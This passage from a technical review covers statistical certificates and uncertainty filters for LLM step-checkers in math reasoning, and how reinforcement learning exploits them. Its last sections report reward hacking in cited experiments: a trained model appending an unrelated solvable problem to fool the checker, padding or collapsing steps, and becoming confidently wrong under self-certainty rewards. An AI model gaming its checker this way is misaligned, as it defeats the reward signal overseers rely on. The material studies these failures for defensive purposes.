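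Most of the wrong certificates were only slightly off. In the last row, the typical selective error was about 12% instead of 11%. A user could probably tolerate that difference, but the certificate's stated 10% failure probability is still misleading. Balaji recommends reporting how often a procedure issues a certificate alongside its coverage.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Other statistical bounds don't solve the problem. Balaji tried two alternatives to the Clopper–Pearson limit, and neither gave higher coverage for any combination. The correction for 20 thresholds costs much more, and a procedure called FS-floor avoids it:

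1. Use the training data to fix a series of thresholds, from strict to loose.
2. Start at the first threshold likely to accept enough calibration cases to pass.
3. Test each threshold in turn with the full failure probability δ, and stop at the first one that fails.
4. Use the last threshold that passed.

FS-floor issues a wrong certificate only if it passes a threshold whose true error is above the target. Because it tests the thresholds in order, it must first pass the earliest such threshold, and the chance of that is at most δ. It therefore does not need to divide δ by the number of thresholds.

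For a 10% target, a test can pass with as few as 22 cases, but a single error then fails it and ends the search. Starting at the minimum size gave lower coverage than the standard procedure when the target was the model's own error rate (13% against 21%). Balaji therefore used simulations to choose a starting size of up to four times the minimum before looking at any calibration labels.

| Target | Coverage, standard | Coverage, FS-floor | Issued, standard | Issued, FS-floor |
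|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 21% | 39% | 33% | 50% |
| Three quarters of it | 5% | 16% | 10% | 28% |
| Half of it | 0.4% | 3% | 1% | 7% |

FS-floor had higher coverage for all 21 combinations at every target. At the middle target, the number of combinations with a certificate in at most 10% of runs fell from 15 to 4. But FS-floor still accepted nothing in 72% of runs at that target.

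More labels would help if the score is good enough. In simulations with a base error of 16% and a target of 12%, a score with an AUROC of 0.76 covered half of the solutions with about 500 calibration problems, while a score with an AUROC of 0.66 didn't reach that coverage even with 3,000. CoT Entropy's AUROC for step verdicts is 0.68, close to that of the weaker score, so certifying a useful share of its verdicts could take thousands of independent labels.

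### Conformal selection

Conformal selection also aims to limit the share of wrong cases among those accepted, but it starts from the calibration cases known to be wrong. For each new case, it counts how many of these wrong cases have an equal or higher score:

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration cases scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of wrong calibration cases)

A low p means that few wrong cases score this well. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule then finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p among the m new cases is at most αr/m, and accepts the r cases with the smallest p. On average, at most a share α of the accepted cases is wrong. But this average counts an empty selection as having no errors, so it can hide the same problem as before.

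The method also limits how small a share of new cases the rule can accept. With 25 wrong calibration cases, p can't be lower than 1/26, so at α = 10% the rule has to accept at least 38.5% of the new cases or none. A more accurate model raises this minimum because it produces fewer wrong cases for calibration.

Conformal selection accepted nothing in 74% of Balaji's runs on average when the target was the model's own error rate. Qwen3-8B had only six or seven wrong calibration cases, so the method needed to select at least 79 solutions to accept any, but the test set contained 55. The method worked well for the weakest model, which supplied 108 wrong cases. An accurate step checker would therefore need a calibration set with many labelled steps to include enough wrong verdicts.

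### New tasks and selected solutions

A certificate applies only while new cases resemble the calibration cases. Balaji applied the scores and thresholds from GSM8K to science questions, common-sense questions and logic puzzles. The test covered 72 combinations of model, benchmark and signal, and the target was each model's error rate on GSM8K.

In 45 of these combinations, the model's error rate on the new benchmark was above the target, and the error rate among accepted solutions exceeded the target in 40 of them. In the 27 combinations where the new benchmark was easier, the error rate among accepted solutions never exceeded the target. The accepted solutions were barely better than the rest, with an error rate typically 94% of the model's overall rate on the new benchmark. For example, OLMo-3-7B got 63% of the logic puzzles wrong, and 62% of the solutions the probe accepted were wrong,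 against a target of 34%.

This test applied both the trained score and the threshold to a new task. Recalibrating the threshold with labels from that task would restore the guarantee, but it wouldn't make the score better at separating right from wrong answers there.

Choosing solutions by their score also breaks the match. Balaji sampled 32 solutions per problem from two models, kept the one with the highest score and applied a threshold calibrated on unselected solutions. Picking the highest score favours good solutions, but also wrong ones that the score overrates. For Qwen3-4B with the probe, the error among accepted solutions rose from about 9% without selection to 15% with the best of 32, against a target of 10%. With confidence as the score, the error rose above the target for both models. With the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, it stayed well below the target.

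These error rates come from few runs, because the procedure issued certificates in only 3% to 14% of runs. The guarantee no longer applied and the issued certificates were often wrong, but because so few were issued, the error exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of all runs. Taken alone, that figure would wrongly suggest that the certificates still worked.

Calibrating on solutions selected the same way restores the guarantee. But with best-of-32 selection, coverage fell to 0.5% or less for three of these four combinations. For the fourth, the probe with Qwen3.5-4B, coverage rose from 9% to 22% because selecting by the probe's score had made the model's answers more accurate.

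### When a stricter threshold lowers the error

Raising the threshold can make the accepted verdicts less reliable. In the toy example of ten step verdicts, raising it from 0.77 to 0.84 removes only verdict G, which is correct, so the selective error rises from 14% to 17%.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) gives a condition that rules this out. A score is rank-calibrated if, for any two thresholds, the cases that score between them are wrong at least as often as the cases above the higher one. The selective error at the lower threshold is a weighted average of the two groups' error rates, so raising the threshold cannot increase the selective error. Suppose 60 cases above 0.9 have an error rate of 5%, and 40 cases between 0.8 and 0.9 have an error rate of 15%. Moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 then lowers the selective error from 9% to 5%. If the two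 error rates were swapped, the same move would raise it from 11% to 15%.

The condition depends only on the order of the scores. It fails when a checker makes some of its mistakes with high confidence, as P(True) did in Ye and colleagues' experiment.

The condition also seems to fail in Abdaljalil and colleagues' own results. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, all six models tested had error rates one to three percentage points higher at 90% coverage than when they answered everything. For four of them, the error rate was higher still at 80% coverage. Error rates did fall at lower coverage. The differences are small and may be partly due to chance, since the accuracies suggest a test set of only about 200 questions. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, abstaining reduced the error rate at both 90% and 80% coverage.

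Such reversals are hard to detect in small samples. Under Abdaljalil and colleagues' bound, an error rate measured on 50 accepted cases can be off by up to 19 percentage points in either direction at 95% confidence.

The guarantees for the Clopper–Pearson procedure and FS-floor don't depend on rank-calibration, though some other methods do rely on a condition of this kind. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses models that keep learning during use, for which a fixed calibration set soon goes out of date. Its method keeps a running total for each candidate threshold, which grows when an accepted output is right and shrinks when it is wrong. With a 10% target error rate, for instance, the method might multiply the total by 1.05 for each right output and by 0.55 for each wrong one. If the true error rate is at or above the target, the total can't grow on average, so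 it is unlikely ever to become very large.

The method treats a threshold as safe once its total is large enough. It then uses the loosest safe threshold, which makes sense only if stricter ones are at least as safe. The resulting bound on selective error holds at every point in time, up to a margin that shrinks as the system releases more outputs. But the method needs a reliable right-or-wrong signal after each output. For most steps in a written solution, getting that signal would require the strong checker, whose use abstention is meant to reduce.

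### From whole solutions to steps

Balaji's results concern whole solutions graded by their final answers, so even a perfect certificate of this kind wouldn't show that the steps are sound.

The same procedure could use labelled steps, but steps from one solution aren't independent. Suppose the minimum of 51 error-free cases consists of steps from seven solutions. In the worst case, the checker's verdicts on each solution are all right or all wrong, so the 51 steps provide only as much evidence as seven independent cases. With the correction for 20 thresholds, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate is then 53% instead of 10%.

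*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating each solution as one case. Its method, CROP, gives every step a risk score and keeps the steps before the first one whose risk exceeds a threshold. CROP calibrates this threshold on labelled solutions, as Rubin-Toles and colleagues do for their filter, so the probability of keeping an error in a new solution from the same source is at most α.

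CROP allows the steps within a solution to depend on each other in any way. Loosening the threshold can only lengthen the kept part, so CROP needs no correction for trying several thresholds. At α = 10%, it can set a threshold with as few as nine calibration solutions if none has an error in the kept part.

So few are enough partly because the guarantee is weaker than a certificate. It holds on average over calibration sets, not for 90% of them. It also counts all solutions, including those with no errors and those from which CROP keeps nothing. In the two datasets that Cheung and colleagues studied most closely, 14% of solutions contained an error, so a limit of 5% would allow CROP to keep an error in about a third of the flawed solutions. The labels came partly or entirely from a stronger language model, so the guarantee covers agreement with that model, not correctness.

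At α = 5%, CROP kept 97% of the steps in arithmetic problems and 82% in GSM8K solutions. A method that had to keep or reject each solution whole kept 96% and 78%. When Cheung and colleagues asked four models to finish the solutions from the kept steps, CROP led to more correct answers than the best alternative in five of eight tests. The kept steps tended to contain more errors in the longest solutions and the hardest problems. The guarantee permits this because it applies only on average.

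CROP also gives an example of how checkers with the same AUROC can lead it to keep different numbers of sound steps. In a solution with two sound steps followed by a wrong one, one checker gives the steps risk scores of 0.7, 0 and 0.8, and another gives 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Both rank the wrong step as the riskiest, so both have a perfect AUROC of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, CROP keeps no steps with the first checker and both sound steps with the second.

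### Other guarantees about steps

A guarantee can also limit false alarms. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2025) uses the scores of a PRM or a judge to stop a solution early if it seems likely to fail. Checking after every step creates many chances for a false alarm. If each check wrongly stopped 5% of successful solutions, independently of the others, about a third of those of average length (7.7 steps) would be stopped before they finished.

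At each step, E-valuator estimates how much more typical the scores so far are of failed solutions than of successful ones. It records the strongest evidence of failure at any step in each successful calibration solution, then sets a threshold that few of these solutions would have crossed. To limit false alarms to 10%, with at most a 10% chance of exceeding that limit, it needs at least 22 successful calibration solutions. On competition problems solved by Claude Sonnet 4, it reduced token use by 16%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

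Sadhuka and colleagues show that calibrated scores alone don't limit false alarms. Their guarantee limits the share of successful solutions that the system stops, but not the share of wrong solutions among those that continue. A solution counts as successful if its final answer is correct.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a certificate for the selective error of single step verdicts. Several results with similar names cover something else:

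- *VeriBound* (2026) bounds the average error of a PRM over all steps, not over the steps it accepts.
- *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) produces a set of steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability, but only for attempts already known to have failed.
- *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) estimates how reliably each step follows from the earlier ones. More sampling makes this estimate more precise, but a precise score still needs a threshold and labelled cases to show how often accepted steps are wrong.

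One simple way to certify step verdicts is to draw one random step from each problem. Ye and colleagues' 150 problems would supply 150 independent steps. Based on the counts reconstructed earlier, their judge would call about 110 of these correct and be wrong about five or six of them. If the rule were to accept every "no error" verdict, a certificate with a 10% target error rate and a 10% failure probability would allow up to six errors, so the rule would pass about two times in three. Choosing the best of 20 thresholds would require a stricter test, which would allow only three errors for the same number of accepted steps. A threshold with the same error rate would then pass about one time in five.

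## Confident errors and training against the checker

An uncertainty filter can only remove mistakes that have high uncertainty scores. If a checker makes the same mistake every time, the wrong verdict gets a low uncertainty score and is still trusted, however strict the threshold is.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a wrong step that is easy to accept. The step, from a solution to an olympiad problem, is the claim that every root of rᵏ + … + r = k other than r = 1 has an absolute value below 1. This is false for k = 2, where the equation r² + r = 2 has the roots 1 and −2. The solution's argument rules out other roots with an absolute value of exactly 1 but overlooks those with a larger absolute value.

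Suppose a judge model also misses the error in all ten of its critiques, and assigns "no error" a probability of 0.99 after each one. CoT Entropy is then 0.06 nats, so the wrong verdict ranks among the most reliable. A hundred critiques wouldn't help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the same 0.99. If each critique had an independent 30% chance of spotting the error, all ten would miss it less than 3% of the time.

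Confident mistakes also limit what a stricter threshold can achieve. Suppose that, of 1,000 verdicts, 60 are wrong with low confidence and 40 are wrong with high confidence. Discarding the 300 most uncertain verdicts might remove all 60 low-confidence mistakes and lower the selective error from 10% to 5.7%. If the next 300 discarded verdicts are all correct, the selective error returns to 10%, because 40 of the remaining 400 verdicts are wrong.

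### How many mistakes are consistent

As of early December 2026, no study appears to have counted how many of a step checker's misses are confident rather than hesitant. *ConfProBench* measures stated confidence, and *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) sorts mistakes by how strict the checker was, but neither shows how often a checker repeats the same miss.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) report figures in *ScalePRM* that allow a rough estimate of how common confident errors are. They had Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times and compared the results with their own labels for 788 steps. A single check agreed with the labels on 76% of steps and a majority vote on 89%, so voting removed a little over half of the disagreements. On the remaining 11%, most of the 16 checks went against the label. Only some of those votes would have been unanimous, so confident errors probably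 affect fewer than 11% of steps in this sample.

Confident errors may be more common on harder material. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 accepted some invalid research-level proofs in every trial. The test included only ten invalid proofs, so it shows that a strong model makes such errors but not how often.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer. In question-answering tests with four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 for other errors but only 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since semantic entropy measures variation between answers and these answers don't vary. But the other methods also did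 worse on self-consistent errors. Even probes trained on the model's internal activations fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

Reasoning before answering seems to make a model's wrong answers match more often, but also to reduce the number of problems it mostly gets wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, taking eight answers per problem. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without, and the rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons of model and benchmark. But the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% without reasoning to 14% with it, on average.

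The second effect is more relevant to step checking, where two wrong yes/no verdicts always match. If it carries over, a judge that reasons will have fewer steps on which most of its critiques are wrong. Althoubi also tried giving confident answers more weight in the vote. Across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, this never beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple comparisons.

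### How accurate step checkers are

ProcessBench scores a checker by the harmonic mean of its accuracy at finding the first error in faulty solutions and its accuracy at accepting correct ones. This score is also called F1, but it differs from the precision-recall F1 used for Rejection-F1. PRMBench tests checkers on errors that a language model inserted into correct solutions.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark, with 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps and marked 42% as wrong, including steps that follow from an earlier mistake. The score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps flagged.

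| Checker | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 42.4 |
| GPRM-14B | 75.8 | 74.6 | – |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 68.8 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 69.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 83.9 |

GPRM-14B, a process reward model from November 2026, judges each reasoning step using the steps that follow and its own earlier verdicts. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, report a gain of 5.4 points on ProcessBench over strong baselines. In their own table, however, the smaller GenPRM-7B is only 1.5 points behind GPRM-14B, and the much older o1-mini, prompted as a judge, is 12 points ahead.

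A good score on ProcessBench doesn't guarantee a good score on harder problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues explain that weak checkers mark nearly every step as correct. For example, the published scores for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted about 98% of sound steps and caught about 10% of wrong ones.

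Wang and colleagues published the Hard2Verify scores for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in August 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step as wrong (81.7% precision), but it missed 37.5% of the wrong steps. Newer models have come out since, so these scores may understate what the best current checkers can do.

Checkers seem to be weakest at detecting omissions and circular reasoning. GPRM-14B scored 82.6 on its best category of inserted errors in PRMBench, but only 65.9 on missing conditions and 64.8 on circular reasoning. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) manually inspected 17 cases where a checker built on GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with GPT-5.4, and found the checker wrong in 13. In ten of those 13, it had accepted a proof that left out an important step. Neither result shows how confident the checkers were when they made these errors.

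A checker's confident flag may be right even when it contradicts the benchmark label. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reviewed cases in which a checker had rejected a proof labelled as correct. For GPT-5 mini and stronger models, most of these rejections identified critical errors that the annotators had missed.

### One model several times, or several models

A model can catch some of the errors it missed if it reads the solution again. Wang and colleagues had three samples of GPT-OSS-120B each list the errors in a solution, then discuss them until they agreed. Balanced F1 on Hard2Verify was 82.3, against 69.3 for the best single sample. With Qwen3.6-27B, it rose from 60.7 to 72.5. Most of the gain came from finding more of the wrong steps.

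Majority voting did much worse, because the samples rarely flagged the same step. Across the groups of models that Wang and colleagues tested, voting caught only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps. Combining all the flags gave most of the benefit of discussion.

If a judge rejects a step in one critique out of ten, CoT Entropy by the discrete count is 0.33, which a filter could easily treat as confident acceptance. A system could instead send every step with at least one rejection to a stronger checker. The gain would probably be smaller for a judge like the one Ye and colleagues used, because a judge that examines one step at a time has to give a verdict on each, while a model that reads a whole solution at once can skip over a step.

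Rereading can't fix an error that the model makes every time (a self-consistent error), but a different model might catch it. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors made by Qwen2.5-14B. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the AUROC for detecting these errors by 0.01 to 0.10.

That low overlap may not carry over to step verdicts. When two models both get a factual question wrong, their answers can still differ, and the disagreement shows that at least one is wrong. Two judges that are both wrong about a step give the same verdict, so comparing their verdicts doesn't reveal the error.

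Different judges also share many mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 items with a fixed set of possible labels. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.391. If ρ is this correlation and k is the number of judges, the panel is worth about

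k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a panel of ten open-weight judges at 3.5, and notes that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed doesn't remove the shared errors. Neither panel was checking mathematical steps, so the correlation there could be higher or lower.

### Disagreement between models as an uncertainty score

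*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's uncertainty by sampling answers from it and from several other models of similar size. The total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the other models. Subtracting the disagreement among the model's own answers leaves the part that comes from the other models.

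The calculation is simple for yes/no verdicts. Count two verdicts as similar only if they are the same. Let p be the probability that the judge accepts a step and q the average probability that the other models accept it. Then

disagreement with itself = 2p(1 − p)

disagreement with the others = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

difference = (2p − 1)(p − q)

If the judge always accepts the step, the difference is 1 − q, the rate at which the other models reject it. If p is 0.5, the difference is zero for any q. In the polynomial roots example, p is 0.99. If the other models accept the step 40% of the time, the uncertainty rises from 0.02 to 0.60, and a filter would discard the verdict.

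Hamidieh and colleagues found the same pattern for whole answers when they tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including grade-school mathematics. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, other models disagreed significantly more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. To keep the number of samples equal, the researchers compared two samples from each of the five models with ten samples from one model. The combined score gave a better AUROC than self-consistency alone and better selective prediction, meaning fewer errors among the answers kept.

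The other models should be about as capable as the first, or their disagreement may only show that they are weaker. On Hard2Verify, for example, a panel that combined GPT-5.4 with much weaker checkers would treat many of GPT-5.4's correct flags as doubtful.

### Asking the same model a different question

A version of P(True), in which the model checks its own answer, takes less compute. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared this with the length-adjusted probability that a model assigns to its chosen option in a multiple-choice test.

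On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the self-check raised the AUROC for Qwen-7B from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the AUROC for Qwen-7B rose only from 0.593 to 0.667, and for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B it fell from 0.614 to 0.494. The self-check helped a smaller Qwen model only with some prompt wordings. The probability often worked better without the length adjustment.

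One explanation is that a second look catches slips but repeats misconceptions. Phalod cautions that the two datasets don't separate these causes cleanly.

Some confident errors depend on what the model is asked, though. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted contradictions into tax cases, such as a couple who file both jointly and separately. The four models that were most accurate on intact cases refused to give a figure in at most 15% of the contradictory ones. When asked only whether the facts were complete and consistent, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Using this check to block answers lowered accuracy on intact cases by at most about five percentage points.

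A step checker could likewise ask separate questions about each step, such as whether it assumes what it is trying to prove. But detecting a false claim about polynomial roots, unlike spotting a contradiction in the text, requires mathematics that the model may get wrong however the question is asked.

### Training for reasoning and willingness to abstain

AbstentionBench, introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests whether models abstain on questions that can't be answered as posed, which are mixed with ordinary ones. According to *TIAR* (2026), the benchmark draws on 20 datasets and covers six situations, including false premises and missing context. Sadowski and Chudziak cite the benchmark's main finding, that training for reasoning reduced performance at abstaining by 24% on average.

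Newer models haven't clearly reversed this. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with the ordinary versions from the same families. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, though four of the six pairs drove this result. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which gave models instructions for a robot, GPT-5.4 abstained less often when set to reason more.

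Some recent models abstain often, but not always on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. With the correct option present, the models abstained on from 0% (ChatGPT 5.6 Terra) to 63% (ChatGPT Astra) of questions. Removing it raised the abstention rate by only five percentage points on average. The tax study found better results for missing facts, as its four most accurate models almost never returned the original answer when a required figure was missing.

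None of these studies repeats AbstentionBench's comparison. They all test whether a model chooses to answer a question, so they matter more for a judge that can answer "unknown" than for a filter with its own threshold.

### Training against a checker

In reinforcement learning, a model writes solutions, each solution receives a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward solutions more likely. If the reward comes from a checker, the model can also increase it by exploiting the checker's errors, which is known as reward hacking. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 solutions already favoured wrong solutions whose scores were too high, and training makes the model more likely to produce them.

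Ye and colleagues propose uncertainty estimates as a defence against reward hacking but don't test this.

A checker can be a good source of rewards. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems using a checker that critiques each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The model averaged 47.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained with rewards based on an answer key and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) notes earlier findings that Qwen2.5-Math models can improve even with random rewards, but random rewards brought no improvement in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

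The good result depended on strict formatting rules for solutions. Without them, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to almost zero. After failing at the actual problem, the model added an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the checker approved that solution.

Rewarding individual steps created other loopholes:

- When 40% of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many small steps. In one example, a 19-step solution grew to 39 steps.
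- When the method divided step rewards by the number of steps, the model put the whole solution into a single step.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a more extreme case, in which a model trained only on step rewards wrote one step and stopped.

### Rewarding a model's own certainty

Rahman and colleagues also tested Intuitor, which has no separate checker and rewards a model for being certain of its own output. The reward rose throughout training, but accuracy collapsed after about 150 steps as the model became confidently wrong. They measured accuracy as the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts, so even repeated sampling no longer found the right answers.

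Another reward counted the most common of 16 answers as correct. Accuracy at first matched that of training on an answer key, but it also collapsed after 150 steps because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

A separate checker with fixed weights prevents the simplest form of this failure. When a model is rewarded for its own certainty, training can make it certain of everything without making it any better at solving problems. With a separate checker, training can raise the reward only by changing what the model writes. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* argues that a checker from another model family is also harder to exploit, because the two models have different biases.

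But the added-problem trick fooled a separate checker, so separation alone isn't enough. Subtracting the checker's uncertainty from its score would help only if the checker is unsure about the solutions that fool it. Consider three invented cases:

| Solution | Score | Uncertainty σ | Score − σ | Score − 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, and unfamiliar to the checker | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
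| Wrong, in a blind spot | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Without a discount, both wrong solutions score higher than the sound one. Subtracting σ lowers the unfamiliar solution's score below the sound one's, but the solution in the blind spot still scores highest, and a larger discount widens its lead. Training would then push the model towards errors that the checker accepts with confidence. The checker in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues output only yes or no, so their results don't show whether it was uncertain about the wrong solutions it accepted.

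### Ways to limit the damage

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes discounting uncertain rewards in reinforcement learning generally. It reduces each reward according to both the reward model's uncertainty about unfamiliar situations and the noise in the human judgements it learned from. It doesn't focus on the steps of mathematical solutions.

Direct tests in mathematics seem to be rare or missing. BetaPRM produces the kind of estimate a discount would need, and Li and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as a use for step scores in general.

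Rahman and colleagues tested the closest design, a method called Selective Advantage. It compares a solution's reward with the average for the same problem. Only the steps marked correct receive credit in an above-average solution, and only the steps marked wrong receive blame in a below-average one. The remaining steps have no effect on training. The method reached 44.0% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when every step shared the credit or blame.

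Selective Advantage ignores steps based on the checker's verdict, regardless of how uncertain that verdict is. A selective version would also ignore steps with uncertain verdicts, but training could then favour steps that the checker can't follow, because mistakes in them would go unpenalised. Subtracting the uncertainty from the reward avoids this problem, but it also penalises correct solutions that use an unusual method.

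*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that a checker harms training directly when it accepts wrong steps, but not when it rejects sound ones. If that is right, a system should require more certainty before rewarding a step than before penalising it.

Another defence is to stop using the step rewards before the model learns to exploit them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained video-editing agents with rewards for both their intermediate steps and the final result. After update 30, the step reward kept rising while the reward for the result fell, because agents kept gathering evidence and often stopped before finishing the edit. Reducing the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem without an uncertainty estimate. But this requires a trustworthy reward for the final result, which is hard to get for proofs.
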